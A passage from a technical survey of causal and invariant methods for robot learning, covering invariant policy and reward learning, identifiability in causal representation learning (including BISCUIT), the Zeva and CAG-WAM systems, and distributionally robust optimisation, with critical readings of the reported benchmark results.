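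In the second test, a simulated robot on a small grid had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. Because the simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, the test colour lay far outside the training range. PPO on the pooled data and IPO both earned an average reward of 0.94 with the training colours. With grey keys, PPO earned 0.80 ± 0.12 and IPO earned 0.85 ± 0.03 over ten runs. The difference in means is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the clearer benefit of IPO is that its results varied much less between runs.

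In the third test, a simulated gripper with a hook had to pull doors open. Hinge friction was 0 or 0.1 in training and between 1.1 and 1.5 in the test. At a friction of 1.1, PPO opened 96.6 ± 2.1% of doors and IPO 99.0 ± 1.3%. At 1.5, PPO opened 78.2 ± 13.7% and IPO 81.0 ± 12.6%. With five runs per method, the difference at 1.5 is about a third of its standard error.

The learned strategies differed more clearly. IPO used the hook as intended in all five runs, while PPO pulled with the outside of the hook in three runs, used the hook as intended in one and mixed the two in another. The outside of the hook works on loose hinges but is less reliable on stiff ones. But if both strategies were optimal at the training frictions, both would satisfy the constraint. Friction also changes the dynamics, so a stiff hinge may need different forces. This makes the premise that optimal actions stay the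 same doubtful here. Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

### Causes of future reward

A policy that maximises reward over many steps needs more than the direct causes of the next reward. In CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the reward at each step, but their velocities determine whether the pole will still be upright a moment later.

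Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, proved which variables are sufficient in a block Markov decision process. In this setting, all environments share the same hidden states, transition probabilities and rewards, but each produces observations from the states in its own way. No observation can come from two different states, so a single observation contains enough information to identify the state. This condition fails if, for example, a cup's weight is part of the state but does not show in the image.

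The theorem applies when the observation is a list of variables, each environment results from an intervention on one of them, and each variable's next value depends only on the present variables and the action. The set $S$ of the reward's causal ancestors consists of the variables that directly determine the reward, their direct causes, the causes of those, and so on. If two observations have the same values for $S$, any given action leads to the same reward and the same probabilities for the next values of $S$, so a policy can treat them as the same state. For the cup, $S$ would include the positions of the cup and gripper but not the wallpaper.

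This kind of state reduction is called a model-irrelevance abstraction. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) restates the theorem with a stricter definition, in which the reduced decision process must be the same in every environment. An optimal policy for the reduced process is then optimal in all the environments.

To find $S$, Zhang and colleagues apply invariant causal prediction repeatedly. They first target the reward, then the future values of the variables found so far. With $n$ variables, each test uses a significance level of $\alpha/n$. Because the method relies on invariant causal prediction, it is restricted to linear relationships and its running time is exponential.

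For learned representations, they bound the error of a model that predicts the next abstract state. If the average error is at most $\delta$ in the training environment, then in a new environment it is at most

$$\delta + 2L\,W_1.$$

Here $L$ limits how quickly the dynamics can change with the abstract state, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of abstract states in the two environments. This is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the model predicts a cup's position to within 0.5 cm, $L=1$, and all cups in the new kitchen stand 10 cm further along the counter, the bound is 20.5 cm. This is too loose to be useful for grasping, although the real error could be much smaller.

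Another bound concerns the value of a policy, meaning its expected discounted future reward. If $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next abstract state, the value that the model assigns to a policy is off by at most

$$\frac{J_R+\gamma L J_D}{1-\gamma},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards and $L$ now limits how quickly the value changes with the abstract state. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 alone allows a value error of 1, which is as large as the whole reward for lifting a cup.

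Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on the total number of samples, not on the number of environments. But $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors over all observations, including those from unseen environments, so more samples from the same two kitchens do not limit the errors in a third kitchen unless the representation is already invariant.

Their method for images splits each observation into a shared part and an environment-specific part, and learns to predict the next observation and the reward. They train a classifier to identify the environment from the shared part, and train the encoder to prevent this. They tested the method on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with two training environments. With new background colours, it predicted more accurately than IRM or a model trained on pooled data. With a new camera angle, its error in predicting an expert's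 actions still increased during training, but more slowly than the baselines' errors. The camera-angle test measured errors on recorded data, so it does not show how well the runner would move under the learned policy.

### Imitation without rewards or trials

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) address a harder case in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*. The learner has only recorded demonstrations, with no rewards, no chance to try out actions and no data from the new environment. They assume that each observation is an invertible function of a shared state $s_t$ and environment-specific noise $\eta_t$, and that the expert responds only to $s_t$. They also assume that the distribution of $s_t$ and its dynamics are the same in every environment, and that nothing hidden influences the expert.

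Their method, ICIL, learns both parts by minimising the sum of five losses:

- $\mathcal{L}_\pi=-\mathbb{E}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is behaviour cloning with $s_t$ as the only input.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=-\mathbb{E}\,H(c(s_t))$ makes the environment hard to identify. The classifier $c$ guesses the environment from $s_t$, and $H$ is the entropy of its guess, which is highest when all environments seem equally likely.
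- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}\,\|x_{t+1}-\hat x_{t+1}\|^2$ is the error in predicting the next observation. The prediction uses one model of how $s_t$ changes in all environments and a separate model of $\eta_t$ for each environment.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mi}}=I(s_t;\eta_t)$ is the mutual information between the two parts, as estimated by another network. Minimising it discourages the network from storing the same information in both.
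- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}\,E(\bar x_{t+1})$ penalises actions that lead away from the demonstrations. Here $\bar x_{t+1}$ is the predicted observation after the policy's own action, and $E$ is a function trained beforehand to be low for observations like the expert's and high for others.

The energy loss addresses the problem that a policy affects its own future observations, but only one step ahead and only from states that the expert visited. The model behind it also learns only from the expert's actions, so its predictions may be poor for the unusual actions that the loss is supposed to discourage.

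The invariance loss in ICIL pushes $s_t$ towards the same distribution in every environment. Like other methods that match feature distributions, ICIL may therefore discard a cause that varies between laboratories, such as an object's weight.

Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on three simulated control tasks and an Atari game. In the control tasks, they added copies of three state variables to the observation, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. At test time, the multiplier was random, between $-1$ and 1. ICIL consistently earned more reward than four standard imitation methods, with 1 to 20 demonstrations per environment. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to those four methods generally did not help and made training less stable. In CartPole, removing the invariance loss reduced ICIL's reward more than removing any other added loss.

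The experiment on the Atari game BeamRider used two training environments, one with images rotated 10 degrees to the left and the other with images rotated 10 degrees to the right. The test images were upright, so a policy only had to interpolate between the two training conditions.

Bica and colleagues also used hospital records to predict whether clinicians would put a patient on a ventilator. They added 20 variables to each record, each of which matched the clinician's decision with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.8 in the test. ICIL predicted 85.5% of the test decisions correctly, compared with 79.4% for the next-best method and 78.3% for behaviour cloning. If the 20 variables were independent of one another given the decision, a policy that relied on them would be wrong in almost every test case. Behaviour cloning's accuracy therefore suggests that it made little use of them,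 in which case ICIL's advantage has another source. Bica and colleagues did not derive a bound on the error in new environments.

### Learning a reward that transfers

An invariant policy is of limited use when the dynamics change so much that different actions are needed, but the goal may still be the same. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) therefore uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function from demonstrations, then uses that function to train a new policy under the changed dynamics.

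They treat each expert as an environment. All the experts pursue the same goal but have different habits, and a reward learned from the pooled data may favour the habits of whichever expert supplied the most demonstrations. To prevent this, they add IRMv1's penalty for each expert. In one common model, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ is proportional to the exponential of its reward, and the reward is a weighted sum of features $\varphi(\xi)$. The penalty for expert $e$ is then

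$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi(\xi)]\big\|^2,$$

the squared difference between the average features in that expert's demonstrations and in the model's trajectories.

Suppose two experts always carry a cup to the sink, one past the window and the other past the stove. The feature "reaches the sink" averages 1 for both, so the model can match it exactly. The feature "passes the window" averages 1 for one expert and 0 for the other. If the model's average is $p$, the penalties add up to $(1-p)^2+p^2$, which is never less than 0.5. Training can avoid this penalty by removing the feature from the representation. On a small grid where three groups of experts took different routes, the reward learned with the penalty increased towards the goal, while the reward learned without it overfitted the demonstrated paths.

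For larger problems, Ovinnikov and colleagues used algorithms that train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's and derive the reward from it. They applied the penalty to the classifier and tested the learned rewards on five simulated walking or running robots. The table gives the true rewards, with their spread, for one of these algorithms, AIRL, after they changed the robots' body masses and trained new policies on the learned rewards.

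| Robot | Demonstrator | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

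Across three algorithms and five robots, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons. Many of its advantages over the smoothness penalty, which stops the reward from changing abruptly, are small compared with the spread. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strength separately for each robot, from four non-zero values for invariance and two for smoothness. They say the method's main limitation is its dependence on this tuning.

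It is also unclear whether invariance caused the improvement. The demonstrations came from pretrained policies, and the researchers diversified them by adding random noise to the actions. If every demonstrator received the same kind of noise, all the "experts" had the same distribution of behaviour. The method would then have no differences between environments to exploit, and the penalty would act only as a general regulariser on the classifier.

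The new policies also needed a million training steps on the altered robots. At 20 steps per second, that would take about 14 hours on a physical robot, not counting falls and repairs. Sonar and colleagues propose treating simulation and reality as two training environments for IPO. However, none of the papers that introduced these four methods reports a test on a physical robot.

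## Recovering causal variables from a robot's observations and actions

Several of the methods so far, including de Haan and colleagues' search over causal graphs, need inputs that are already separate variables, such as the positions of the cup and its shadow. But a camera produces pixels, and a single pixel may depend on the cup, the lamp and the arm. Schölkopf and colleagues define causal representation learning as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as pixels, and note that most research on causality starts with those variables already given.

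### When a variable counts as recovered

Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_n)$ be the hidden variables of a scene and $x=g(z)$ the image they produce. The learner fits its own hidden variables $\hat z$ and its own image function. The true variables are identifiable under a set of assumptions if every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the distribution of the data has

$$\hat z_{\pi(i)}=\phi_i(z_i)\quad\text{for every } i,$$

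where $\pi$ is a reordering and each $\phi_i$ is an invertible function of one variable. The model may give the cup's position in inches instead of centimetres, or list the lamp before the cup. It may not output the sum of the two positions.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) calls this elementwise disentanglement. It also defines a weaker version, block disentanglement, in which the learned variables for a group are an invertible function of that whole group. For example, a model could mix the cup's position with its angle, as long as it kept both separate from the lamp. That may be enough for a policy, since a network can still recover the cup's position from the mixed values.

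### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose that the cup's position $z_1$ and the lamp's position $z_2$, measured from their averages, are independent normal variables with variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both new variables have variance 1, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2=0$. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$. A model that uses them as its hidden variables, with an image function that first undoes the rotation, produces the same distribution of images. We therefore cannot tell which model is right by collecting more images. But if someone moves the lamp by 10 cm, $u_1$ changes by about 7 cm, and a policy that treats $u_1$ as the cup's position will reach for the wrong place.

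Other distributions have the same problem. Transforming each independent continuous variable into a standard normal one, rotating, and transforming back gives new independent variables that each mix the old ones. Also recording the actions does not solve the problem because, according to *CausalWAM* (2026), two models can agree on the joint distribution of observations and actions while their hidden variables differ by an arbitrary invertible transformation.

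### What an intervention adds

If someone moves the lamp over a wider range, raising its variance to 4, then $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. They therefore no longer fit a model in which the variables are independent in both datasets. If the lamp's average position shifts by 3 instead, $u_1$ and $u_2$ remain independent and both averages move by 2.1. The rotated model still fits, unless one also assumes that the intervention changed only one variable. Identifiability therefore depends on assumptions about what changed, as well as on the data.

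Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, prove that a learner can recover causal variables without being told which one each intervention changed, such as the position of a lamp. The proof relies on mild assumptions and requires pairs of observations from before and after random interventions. A robot could approximate these pairs by taking a picture, making one random change and taking another picture, provided that nothing else moves in between.

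Video also helps identify the true variables because most things stay the same from one frame to the next. If the arm nudges one cup, one position changes in the true variables, but several may change in a rotated version of them. Some methods therefore look for variables that change or influence one another as little as possible. These assumptions can also be restrictive. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) point out in *BISCUIT* that one such method, by Lachapelle and others, requires that no two variables have the same set of direct causes.

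### A theorem with two interventions per variable

One theorem for nonlinear images comes from work by von Kügelgen and others (2023) and by Varıcı and others (2025). Acartürk and colleagues list its premises:

1. The image function $g$ is smooth and loses no information.
2. Each intervention changes the mechanism of exactly one variable.
3. The interventions are hard, so the new value does not depend on the variable's usual causes.
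4. Each variable $z_i$ undergoes two interventions, which draw it from the densities $q_i$ and $\bar q_i$. The two datasets come as a matched pair.
5. The derivative of $\log(q_i/\bar q_i)$ is non-zero almost everywhere.
6. The samples in each dataset are independent, and the learner knows the number of hidden variables.

The conclusion is elementwise disentanglement. The main idea of the proof is to compare the two datasets for the same variable. If $p_i(x)$ and $\bar p_i(x)$ are the densities of images in these datasets, then

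$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{\bar p_i(x)}=\log\frac{q_i(z_i)}{\bar q_i(z_i)}.$$

The mechanisms of all other variables are the same in both datasets, so they cancel, as does the factor for the change from variables to images. The left side depends only on the data, and a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart would estimate it. The right side depends only on $z_i$. An alternative model must reproduce the left side with a function of one of its own variables, $\hat z_j$. Changing any $z_k$ other than $z_i$ does not change the value of that function. Since the function's derivative is non-zero almost everywhere, $\hat z_j$ cannot depend on $z_k$.

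If an experimenter draws the lamp's position from a normal distribution with variance 1 in one dataset and variance 4 in the other, the log ratio is $\log 2-3z_i^2/8$, regardless of the cup's position. This requires two datasets per variable, so a scene with six numbers for the cup's pose, six joint angles and two lamp coordinates would need 28 datasets.

This proof fails for soft interventions. For example, a sticky patch on the counter changes how far a given push moves the cup, so the ratio depends on the push as well as on the cup's final position. Acartürk and colleagues replace premises 2 to 5 with two conditions on the interventions as a whole. The group of affected variables must contain all of its members' direct causes, and the changes in the gradients of the log densities must together span the group. A group of $m$ variables then needs at least $m$ interventions, but each may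 change several variables at once. They prove that block disentanglement is possible under these weaker conditions. They also report that their method still retained significant information about the group in a simulated robot pose estimation task where the data violated further premises.

### BISCUIT

A robot's cheapest interventions are its own actions. Lippe and colleagues assume that each action either touches a given variable or leaves it alone, and that the learner knows the action but not what it touched. Pressing a button, opening a door and bumping into a moving object all count as touches. Let $I_{t,i}$ be 1 if the action touches variable $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

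$$p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_{t,i}\mid z_{t-1},I_{t,i}),\qquad I_{t,i}=f_i(a_{t-1},z_{t-1}).$$

The product means that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next. The theorem also assumes that the image function loses no information, and it has two further premises.

- Every variable has its own pattern of touches. Whatever the previous state, no $I_{t,i}$ is a fixed function of another. This rules out two variables that the robot always touches together, and also a variable that it never touches.
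- Touching has sufficiently varied effects. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log density of $z_{t,i}$ when touched minus its log density when untouched. Either $\Delta_i$ is curved, meaning that at every value of $z_{t,i}$ its second derivative is non-zero for some previous state, or its slopes at $n+1$ previous states form linearly independent vectors for the different variables.

Normal distributions show why the last premise has two versions. If a touch changes a variable's variance, $\Delta_i$ is quadratic and therefore curved. If a touch only moves the average from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, $\Delta_i$ is a straight line with slope $(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\sigma^2$. In that case, the size of the shift must depend on the previous state, and differently for each variable. Lippe and colleagues expect this when an arm hits moving objects, because each object's path depends on its own position and velocity.

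Under these premises, any model of this form that matches the distribution of the next image, given the previous image and the action, recovers every variable, up to reordering the variables and transforming each one separately. The rotated pair shows how binary touches help. Suppose that touching the cup or the lamp moves its average from 0 to 1. Across the four combinations of touches, each true variable has two possible averages, but each rotated variable has three: 0, 0.71 and 1.41 for $u_1$, and $-0.71$, 0 and 0.71 for $u_2$. A single on-off switch per variable can produce only two averages, which rules out the rotated model.

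The proof by Lippe and colleagues generalises this example in four steps. First, since neither image function loses information, an invertible map connects the true variables with the learned ones. Second, every combination of touches produces a different distribution, so the learned model must distinguish the same combinations. If two combinations produced the same distribution, the ratio of touched to untouched density would be constant for some variable. Both densities integrate to 1, so that constant would be 1 and touching would have no effect, which contradicts the premises. Third, dividing the densities for different actions cancels the factor from the change of variables, and the remaining equations force the learned touches to match the true ones, apart from their order and which value means "touched". Finally, once the touches match, each learned variable can depend on only one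 true variable.

The number of actions can be small. If the touches do not depend on the previous state, $k$ actions allow $2^{k-1}-1$ different patterns, because a pattern and its reverse count as one and constant patterns do not count. Six variables therefore need four actions, and 18 need six. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves a theorem that does not require binary touches, but it needs $2n+1$ actions for $n$ variables, or 37 for 18. For normal noise, the theorem's condition fails if the actions change only the mean of the next state, because the condition's second-derivative part is then zero. At least some actions must change each variable's variance.

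### How well BISCUIT recovers simulated variables

The BISCUIT training method uses an autoencoder to compress images into hidden variables. For each variable, a small network predicts from the action and the previous state whether the action affected it. The network's output starts as a continuous number and becomes nearly binary during training. For complex images, a separate network first learns to compress them, and a second stage then separates the variables.

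In the simplest test, a simulated arm touched tiles whose colours encoded six or nine variables. BISCUIT recovered them accurately, even with the minimum of four or five sets of touches. Its learned touches matched the true ones with an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 98%.

The table shows two harder tests. For each true variable, "match" is the share of its variation that its assigned learned variable explains, and "leakage" is the highest share that any other learned variable explains. Both are averaged over the true variables. A perfect method scores 1 on match and 0 on leakage.

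| Method | CausalWorld, match | CausalWorld, leakage | iTHOR, match | iTHOR, leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iVAE | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| LEAP | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| DMS | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| BISCUIT | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

CausalWorld (Ahmed et al., 2020) is a simulated benchmark in which a three-fingered robot manipulates objects in an enclosed space, and the experimenter can intervene on properties such as colour and friction. The benchmark doesn't guarantee identifiability, so any guarantee has to come from the method under test. BISCUIT's theorem does not strictly apply to CausalWorld, because a collision's effect depends on the speed and direction of the fingers, and because the robot appears in the image.

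Lippe and colleagues recorded the robot's contacts with a cube. They treated the cube's position, rotation and velocity as one variable, because the robot always affects them together. The other six variables were three fingertip colours and three friction values. The friction values also appeared in the image as colours, though a real camera would not show friction this way. BISCUIT had much higher match scores than the other methods, which failed to reconstruct the arms and the cube. This advantage may come partly from BISCUIT's separate stage for learning to compress images rather than from binary touches. BISCUIT's F1 score for detecting contact with the cube was 50%. Contacts occurred in about 5% of frames, so always predicting contact would score about 10%.

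The iTHOR result is better evidence because the other methods mostly reconstructed the images well there but still mixed the variables. This simulated kitchen has 18 variables, including whether the microwave is on and where the plate stands. BISCUIT separated most of them but partly mixed the egg with the plate, two objects that could not overlap or be held at the same time. Lippe and colleagues also used the learned variables to generate an image of a raw egg on a burning stove, a combination that never occurs in the simulator because the egg cooks instantly. All these tests measure how well a method recovers variables, and none involves training a policy on the result.

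### Which premises a real arm meets

Both theorems assume, as block Markov decision processes do, that a single observation determines the state. But one image does not show weight, friction or speed, and a wrist or a bottle often hides part of the cup. Touch sensors, a second camera or a short history of frames can supply some of the missing information.

A push usually changes a cup's position and angle together, so BISCUIT's theorem cannot separate them, although a result for blocks of variables might still separate the cup from everything else. If the robot always lifts a cup with its saucer, the two share a pattern of touches, so the theorem cannot separate them either. Lifting the cup alone would solve this, but more videos of the same lift would not. Two touching cups are harder to deal with because a push on one moves the other within the same frame, which violates the assumption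 that variables influence one another only between time steps.

BISCUIT's proof needs the touched and untouched distributions to cover the same range of values, because otherwise $\Delta_i$ becomes infinite. Even an object at rest violates this premise. An untouched cup on a level counter stays exactly where it was, while a touched cup can end up in many places. The good results in simulation suggest that BISCUIT tolerates some violations of this kind, but the theorem does not explain why.

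The most serious gap concerns things that the arm never touches. In the cup task, the lamp created the spurious shadow. BISCUIT requires actions that sometimes touch the lamp, and Liu and colleagues' condition requires actions that change its next state, so an arm that only handles cups satisfies neither. *CausalWAM* makes the related criticism that most results for hidden processes over time aim to recover all hidden variables, so their conditions have to hold even for variables that the robot could ignore. A person could move the lamp at random between recordings, which would be a hard intervention on a single variable, but this approach would need a person or a second mechanism for every nuisance that matters.

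Acartürk and colleagues observe that each of the usual assumptions may be reasonable in some setting, but physical systems may not satisfy all of them at once. Robot video violates further assumptions, because consecutive frames are far from independent and nobody knows exactly how many hidden variables a kitchen contains.

### From known variables to a good policy

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that a policy is "inherently robust to distribution shifts" if the model identifies causal predictors and uses only those. Identifiability does not ensure that a policy uses only causal predictors, because it recovers every variable, including the lamp and the shadow, without indicating which ones the policy should use. In the cup task, ERM relied on the shadow even though it received the variables directly. *CausalWAM* proposes to select the relevant hidden variables by looking for the causes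 of the demonstrated actions. But the effects of an action can also predict it, as the brake light did, so it is not safe to select variables by prediction alone.

Two further problems remain even with the right selection. Suppose that $h(x)$ is the learned estimate of the variables, converted to the true order and scale, and that the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of error in the variables. On recorded data from a new environment $e$,

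$$R^e(\pi\circ h)\le R^e(\pi\text{ with the true } z)+L\,\mathbb{E}^e\|h(x)-z\|.$$

Identifiability in the training environments does not bound either term. The first term can be large if the new kitchen has 800 g cups and the policy has practised only with cups of 200 to 300 g, because the policy can know the weight exactly and still not know how firmly to grip. The last term can be large if a new lens changes how the scene produces images, and Lu and colleagues' nonlinear version of IRM has the same limitation. A theorem in the opposite direction, from robust behaviour to a causal model, does not bound either term.

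### Selecting variables by intervening in a simulator

Programmers have already named the variables in a simulator, so researchers don't need to recover them from pixels, only to find out which ones matter. Lee and others did this in 2021 with a method called CREST. *CAG-WAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CREST as using interventions in internal models to identify the state variables relevant to a manipulation policy.

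Interventions can be exact in simulation because a program can restore the same scene precisely, which a physical robot can rarely do. The program can change only the cup's colour and check whether the same motion still succeeds, then do the same for weight, friction and lamp position. Testing $n$ variables one at a time takes only $n$ comparisons.

This selects among known variables, so it doesn't need an identifiability theorem for hidden ones. The result depends on the scene used for the test. For example, a change in friction may make no difference to a light cup but determine whether a heavy one slips. Varying friction only with light cups would then wrongly mark it as irrelevant. Nor can a simulator be used to test the importance of something it leaves out, such as a wet handle. On the real robot, a sensor still has to measure the selected variables.

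### Zeva

*Zeva* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot learn from the effects of its actions during deployment without changing the policy's weights. After each short sequence of actions, an encoder combines the image features, the actions and the observed change in those features into two vectors. One represents progress through the task, and the other, called the causal interaction signal, represents the effect of the actions. A short-term memory stores recent signals within an attempt, and a persistent memory keeps signals across attempts at the same task. The robot retrieves signals from similar stages of the task and gives them to the policy as extra context.

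The interventions are the robot's own actions in the real scene. The effect is recorded as the difference between the features before and after the action, so if a person moves the beaker in the meantime, that movement is included. Training rewards signals that predict visual changes, and other parts of the encoder's loss group recordings by task and put their stages in order. These losses do not require the signal to separate one physical variable from another, and Chen and colleagues prove no identifiability result.

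They tested Zeva on a real two-armed robot in a chemistry laboratory. The table gives success rates in per cent on five tasks, with 20 episodes for each entry. The first row is Cosmos3-Edge, the model this version of Zeva builds on, and the last column is the average.

| Version | Pick up tube | Place beaker | Pour water | Titration | Salt solution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge | 80 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 60 | 63 |
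| Zeva, both memories | 100 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 78 |
| Zeva, no persistent memory | 85 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| Zeva, no brief memory | 80 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Zeva, neither memory | 65 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 42 |

Zeva drops from 78% to 42% without its memories, so it clearly uses them. But the drop overstates what they add, because Zeva without memories does worse than the plain model on every task. Its policy may have learned to rely on the extra context. With its memories, Zeva beats the plain model by 15 percentage points, which also includes any effect of the different training.

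Chen and colleagues also report that cumulative success in simulation rose from 26% to 45%, 70% and then 73% as experience accumulated. Cumulative success counts an episode as solved once any attempt succeeds, so it cannot fall. If each attempt independently had a 26% chance of success, a robot with no memory would reach 45% after two attempts, 59% after three and 70% after four. This comparison is rough, because some episodes are harder than others and because Chen and colleagues describe the four figures both as repeated attempts and as selected milestones. Still, the rise is weak evidence of learning. The version without persistent memory is a better control, and it scored 13 points lower on the real robot.

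Another test replaced the retrieved signals with signals from other tasks. The most similar signals reduced success from 100% to 95% for picking up a tube and left it at 80% for pouring water, while random ones reduced it to 55% and 45%, respectively. This shows that the content of the signals matters, but not that it is causal. The most similar signal is by definition a small change to the policy's input, and a signal that encoded only the stage of the motion could give the same result. The most direct test of the causal part would remove the observed effects and measure success. Chen and colleagues removed them from the encoder but compared only a plot of the resulting vectors, in which the tasks overlapped more.

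### CAG-WAM

Guo and colleagues start from the fact that a scene can change without the robot's help. If a cup is already sliding towards the gripper, a poor action may still end well. Their system uses a world model, a network that predicts future video, to compare two futures from the same observation: one with a candidate action and one without it. A single evaluator scores both, and the difference is the causal action gain,

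$$G_i=Y_i-Y_{\text{env}}.$$

During training, reinforcement learning encourages actions with a positive gain and discourages those with a negative one. During deployment, if the first proposed action has a gain below 0.05, the policy uses the predicted futures to generate a second proposal. The robot then executes an action 30% of the way from the first proposal to the second. For example, if an action scores 0.60 and doing nothing scores 0.58, the gain is only 0.02, so the policy revises the action. It would not revise an action that scores 0.40 if doing nothing scores 0.10, because the gain is 0.30.

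The method intervenes on the action inside the learned world model. Guo and colleagues justify this with a causal graph in which the current observation influences both the action and how the environment changes, creating a non-causal path between the action and the score. Their adjustment formula averages over observations to remove this path. However, the system always compares futures that start from the same observation, which already blocks the path. The graph therefore supports comparing actions within one scene, but it does not by itself explain why subtracting $Y_{\text{env}}$ should improve training.

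Suppose two candidates score 0.7 and 0.5. Training discourages both if doing nothing scores 0.8 and encourages both if it scores 0.2, but the gap between their gains is 0.2 either way. In basic reinforcement learning, subtracting the same number from every candidate's score leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, although it affects the noise and, in the clipped version that Guo and colleagues use, the size of individual updates. The subtraction matters more during deployment, where the difference between a candidate's score and the score for doing nothing determines whether to revise an action.

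No theorem guarantees that the system recovers hidden variables. A more relevant result appears in *WhatIf* (2026), which gives conditions for learning the effect of one action from recorded data:

$$p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,\mathrm{do}(a_t)).$$

Here $h_t$ is the recorded history. The equation holds if there is no hidden confounding, setting the action leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, the recorded outcome is the one that setting the action would produce, and the data include that action after such a history. The last condition could be a problem for CAG-WAM. Demonstrators rarely stand still while a cup slides away, so a world model may have few examples of what happens without an action.

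In simulation, CAG-WAM succeeded in 74.2% of trials on the 24 tasks of the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 71.5% for the next-best system, Cosmos Policy. On the LIBERO benchmark it reached 99.8%, against 98.5% for the best competitors. These comparisons do not separate the effect of the causal action gain from the effects of the additional reinforcement learning and the second proposal. No experiment in the paper's main text replaces only $Y_{\text{env}}$ with an ordinary baseline, such as the average score of the candidates. The main text shows one example in which the robot recovers from a slip with revision and fails without it.

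## Worst-case training over an uncertainty set

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the designer specifies how far new conditions may depart from the training data, then trains the policy to minimise expected loss under the worst conditions allowed. Unlike invariant learning and causal representation learning, DRO does not require finding out which features or variables matter. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

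### The objective

Let $Z$ be one example, such as an image with the right grasp or the record of a whole trial, and let $\ell(\pi;Z)$ be the policy's loss on it. DRO solves

$$\min_\pi\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\pi;Z)],$$

where the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the distributions against which the policy should be protected. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains only the training distribution $P$, this is ordinary training. If it contains all mixtures of a fixed list of data groups, the method is group DRO. Most of the theory uses a ball, which contains every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$ of $P$.

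DRO differs from training against small changes to each input because it limits the change to the distribution as a whole, so an imagined adversary can concentrate that change on the few examples where it does the most damage. Suppose a gripper always closes at the same point and fails if the cup is 5 cm or more away, and every training cup stood at that point. If the adversary may move each cup by up to 1 cm, the gripper never fails. If it may instead move the cups by 1 cm on average, it can move 20% of them by 5 cm and leave the others alone, and the gripper then fails in 20% of trials.

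### Divergence balls

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log(q(Z)/p(Z))]$, where $q$ and $p$ are the probabilities or densities of $Q$ and $P$. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any weight to something that has probability zero under $P$. A KL ball around the training distribution $P$ therefore contains only reweighted versions of $P$. If 90% of the training objects are mugs and 10% are glasses, some distributions in the ball have more glasses, but none includes bowls, however large the radius.

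The same is true of the Pearson chi-squared divergence but not of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 allows a tenth of the objects to be anything, including bowls. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on these balls adds a condition that rules out unseen examples.

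Finding the worst distribution in a KL ball looks like a search over infinitely many candidates, but it reduces to a search for one number:

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

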